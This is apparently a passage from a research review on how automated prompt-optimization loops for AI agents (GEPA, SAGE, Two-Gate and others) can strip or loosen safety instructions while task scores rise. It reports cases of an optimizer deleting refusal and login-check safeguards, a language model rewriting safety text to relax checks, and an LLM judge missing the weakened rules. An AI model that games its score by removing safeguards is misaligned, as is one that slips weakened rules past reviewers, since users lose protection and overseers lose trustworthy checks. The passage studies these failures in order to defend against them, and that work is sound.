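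Adding harm tasks has the opposite effect when each safeguard is the only one against its trap. In that version of OpsSim, the small-audit gate lost protection in five of six loops when harm tasks made up 10% of the batch, in two when they made up 30%, and in one when they made up 50%.

More statistical power can therefore make a loop safer or less safe, depending on what it helps detect. Power to detect gains helps the optimizer find any change that raises the task score, including removing a safeguard that lowers the score, while power to detect harm helps the gate reject harmful changes. In the running example, going from 40 to 120 ordinary tasks doesn't change the 22% chance that a candidate that complies with 3% of harmful prompts will refuse all 50 in the check. But if that candidate raised its task score by dropping a refusal instruction, the larger task batch makes the optimizer more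 likely to adopt it.

Refusal instructions could plausibly make agents complete fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents stored examples of refusals had this effect, though it also reduced harmful behaviour.

Correcting the task test for repeated use doesn't solve this problem. In simulations by So and colleagues, a betting test of the kind PACE uses cut the risk of losing protection after 200 rounds to 12% in AppWorld, where deletions passed mainly by luck. The risk was still 80% in three-step OpsSim, where deletions brought real gains.

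### When the model changes

A smaller safety margin matters when another part of the system changes, such as the model. The researchers ran the final AppWorld harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek on Qwen3-30B instead. Harnesses from the paired test misused logins in 0.4% of runs, and those from the greedy, split-half and small-audit gates did so in 30%. In one small-audit loop, the gate had accepted three deletions, leaving only VERIFY. That harness had a harm rate of 2.5% with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

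The two models relied on different safeguards. For DeepSeek, VERIFY was almost as good as AUTH. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when the harness had AUTH and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH.

With the stronger models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap between the two groups of harnesses was much smaller, at only 2.5 points. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the harmless tasks, so few developers would choose it for this job. The experiment by So and colleagues shows what lost redundancy can do after a model change, but they do not estimate how often developers make such a change without testing again.

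The model's own training may be the other safeguard for refusals. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, the researchers removed the instruction to get confirmation before changing a customer's data. DeepSeek still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes. If a model already refuses harmful requests without being told to, an optimizer could delete the refusal instruction, and the loss would appear only when the developer switched to a less cautious model.

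### What GEPA changed

So and colleagues also ran the real GEPA optimizer three times on AppWorld, with a budget of 800 scored runs each time and task success as the only score. GEPA could edit the heading of the notes, the template for each note, the rules about logins and a list of task tips. Validation scores rose by up to 22 points, but the final harnesses solved 35% to 45% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

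All three final harnesses kept the login rules word for word, and none caused harm with DeepSeek. However, two had a new note template that included an instruction to log in with the stored details. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused logins in 2 of 40 runs under one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 under the other, compared with none of 80 under the original.

This is weak evidence about how often GEPA causes such problems. The five incidents with one harness came from only three tasks. Treating all runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.003, but a test that counts tasks gives 0.125. The evidence does show that a harness can become less safe while its safety rules stay the same.

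A language model judge that read the edits didn't find the problem either. It flagged 17 of GEPA's 45 rewrites of the login rules as weakening a safeguard, but the researchers confirmed only two. Most of the other 15 had made a rule stricter. The judge also marked every safeguard as intact in the two harnesses that later caused harm.

### Freezing the safety text

One remedy is to stop the optimizer from editing the safeguards. In 18 of the 411 loops, a language model was told to make the AppWorld harness cheaper and could rewrite it freely. It seldom deleted a whole safeguard but often loosened one, for example by telling the agent to check the account only when it was unsure who owned the login. Of ten accepted edits to the safety text, seven relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so a larger task test would also have favoured them.

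In four of these loops, the researchers restored the original safety text before testing each candidate. The final harnesses from these four loops solved 73% of new tasks, compared with 60% for those from three greedy loops without this protection. The protected harnesses caused no harm with DeepSeek and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. One protected harness had a new tip, outside the restored text, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks".

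Freezing part of the prompt requires no extra model runs, but the developer has to know which text matters. For refusals, I would keep the refusal instructions in a block that the optimizer can't edit and still run the refusal check on the whole prompt. GEPA's new template shows why both are necessary.

### Testing with one safeguard removed

The one-removed audit tests directly for redundancy. For a candidate with four safeguards, it creates four versions, each missing a different safeguard. To be accepted, the candidate must satisfy the greedy rule, and every version must have at most 5% harm in 30 runs.

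The six AppWorld loops with this audit took 1,228 harm runs. At a similar cost, the audit preserved more safeguards than the large audit in all six matched pairs of loops. In three-step OpsSim, the requirement for redundancy was much more expensive in task success:

| Gate in three-step OpsSim | Ended unprotected | Harmless tickets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| Greedy, with CONFIRM frozen | 0 of 6 | 95% |
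| One-removed audit | 0 of 6 | 65% |

Thirty runs per version is also a small sample. A version with a true harm rate of 10% passes 18% of the time. In the AppWorld loops, four of the 22 decisions accepted a candidate that the full measurements would have rejected. The audit also tests whether each safeguard is necessary, not whether its wording is still as strong. In all three loops where the language model rewrote the text freely, the audit allowed it to weaken VERIFY.

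For refusals at a 3% limit, a developer could apply the 521-prompt plan to the candidate and to each of the four reduced versions. That takes 2,605 runs per candidate, or about 104,000 for all 40. Testing only the candidate the optimizer is about to adopt would take far fewer runs. As with separate limits for each category, the five tests need no further correction. But even if all five versions have a true failure rate of 1%, they would all pass only about 82% of the time, assuming independent results.

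### What SAGE would guarantee for refusals

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a gate that counts broken tasks more heavily than repaired ones. It runs both versions on the same items and counts the wins, w, which only the candidate solves, and the regressions, ℓ, which only the current version solves. The developer chooses a penalty λ of at least 1. SAGE accepts the candidate if it meets three conditions:

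- w is greater than λℓ.
- The probability of w or more wins among the w + ℓ discordant pairs is below the chosen error rate, if each pair is a win with probability λ/(1 + λ).
- The share of previously solved items that the candidate breaks is within a cap.

With λ = 1, the second condition is McNemar's test. A higher penalty requires more wins. At a 5% error rate, these are the minimum numbers:

| Regressions | Wins needed, λ = 1 | Wins needed, λ = 3 |
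|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 7 | 17 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 |

In 19 of 20 settings across five task benchmarks and four models, SAGE reduced the share of solved items that accepted edits broke, and it tied in the other. Final scores averaged 8.7 points higher than with a gate that accepted any edit that raised the average score. None of the benchmarks measured refusals.

If a developer mixed harmful prompts with ordinary tasks, SAGE would still let task gains offset harmful answers. Suppose the set has 300 tasks and 50 harmful prompts, and λ is 3. A candidate that solves 21 more tasks, breaks none that were solved before and newly fails on two harmful prompts would satisfy the first two conditions. It would probably also satisfy the cap, because two regressions are a tiny share of the items the current version gets right.

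Running SAGE on harmful prompts alone has the same drawback as PACE, because a candidate passes only if it refuses significantly better than the current prompt. A developer could instead use only the cap, set at zero, on a separate set of harmful prompts. This applies the no-failures rule to new failures, but with 50 prompts, a candidate that newly fails on 2% of requests would still pass 36% of the time.

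SAGE's error guarantee, like PACE's, covers one comparison and not the whole loop, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a guarantee on average reward leaves out

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a guarantee that does extend over many updates. They divide performance into tasks the current agent fails and tasks it already does successfully. If the agent's failure rate is Z and the average change on successful tasks is at most δ, counting gains and losses alike, then

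overall gain ≥ gain from failed tasks − (1 − Z) × δ

With a 20% failure rate and δ at 5 percentage points, repairs must add more than 4 points to the overall score to outweigh the worst possible losses. The Two-Gate rule estimates both quantities, allows for sampling error, and accepts the candidate only if the remaining gain is positive. The gains add up over successive updates, with a limit on the total error rate.

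The rule needs a lot of data even for ordinary tasks. An experiment on programming problems produced 288 candidate changes. In a later evaluation, 26% to 39% of each group met the target, but a related validation rule with 48 tasks per setting accepted only two of the 288.

The guarantee's main weakness for refusals is that it covers only average reward. Cai and colleagues show that if a group makes up a share w of the successful tasks, the average change within that group can be as large as δ/w. If harmful requests are 1% of those tasks and δ is 5 points, the limit is 500 points, which rules out nothing. Keeping the change on harmful requests within two points would require a δ of 0.02 points.

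So and colleagues tested a gate with this kind of dilution. It required the 95% upper bound on added harm to be at most 10 percentage points across the whole batch, but only a tenth of the tasks were harm tasks. The harm rate on those tasks could therefore rise by almost any amount, and two of six loops ended unprotected.

Cai and colleagues also describe a stricter limit that protects every group above a chosen size. In the worst case, protecting groups as small as 1% takes about 100 times as many samples as estimating the overall average. A developer who knows that harmful requests are the group of concern can avoid this increase by testing those requests separately.

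Applying Two-Gate to harmful requests alone wouldn't work well either, because it requires the new prompt to improve on the current one. If the current prompt already refuses 99% of harmful requests, the largest possible gain is one percentage point, and the error allowances have to fit within it. At a 5% error rate for each estimate, the published formulas would require more than 70,000 harmful requests, each run more than 70,000 times on both versions of the prompt. Like Sengupta's formulas, they don't account for how rarely failures occur.

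The guarantee also depends on the grader's accuracy. If the measured reward can differ from an answer's true value by up to ε, the guaranteed gain shrinks by 2ε. With pass-or-fail grading, ε is 1 if the grader can misjudge even one answer, and the guarantee disappears.
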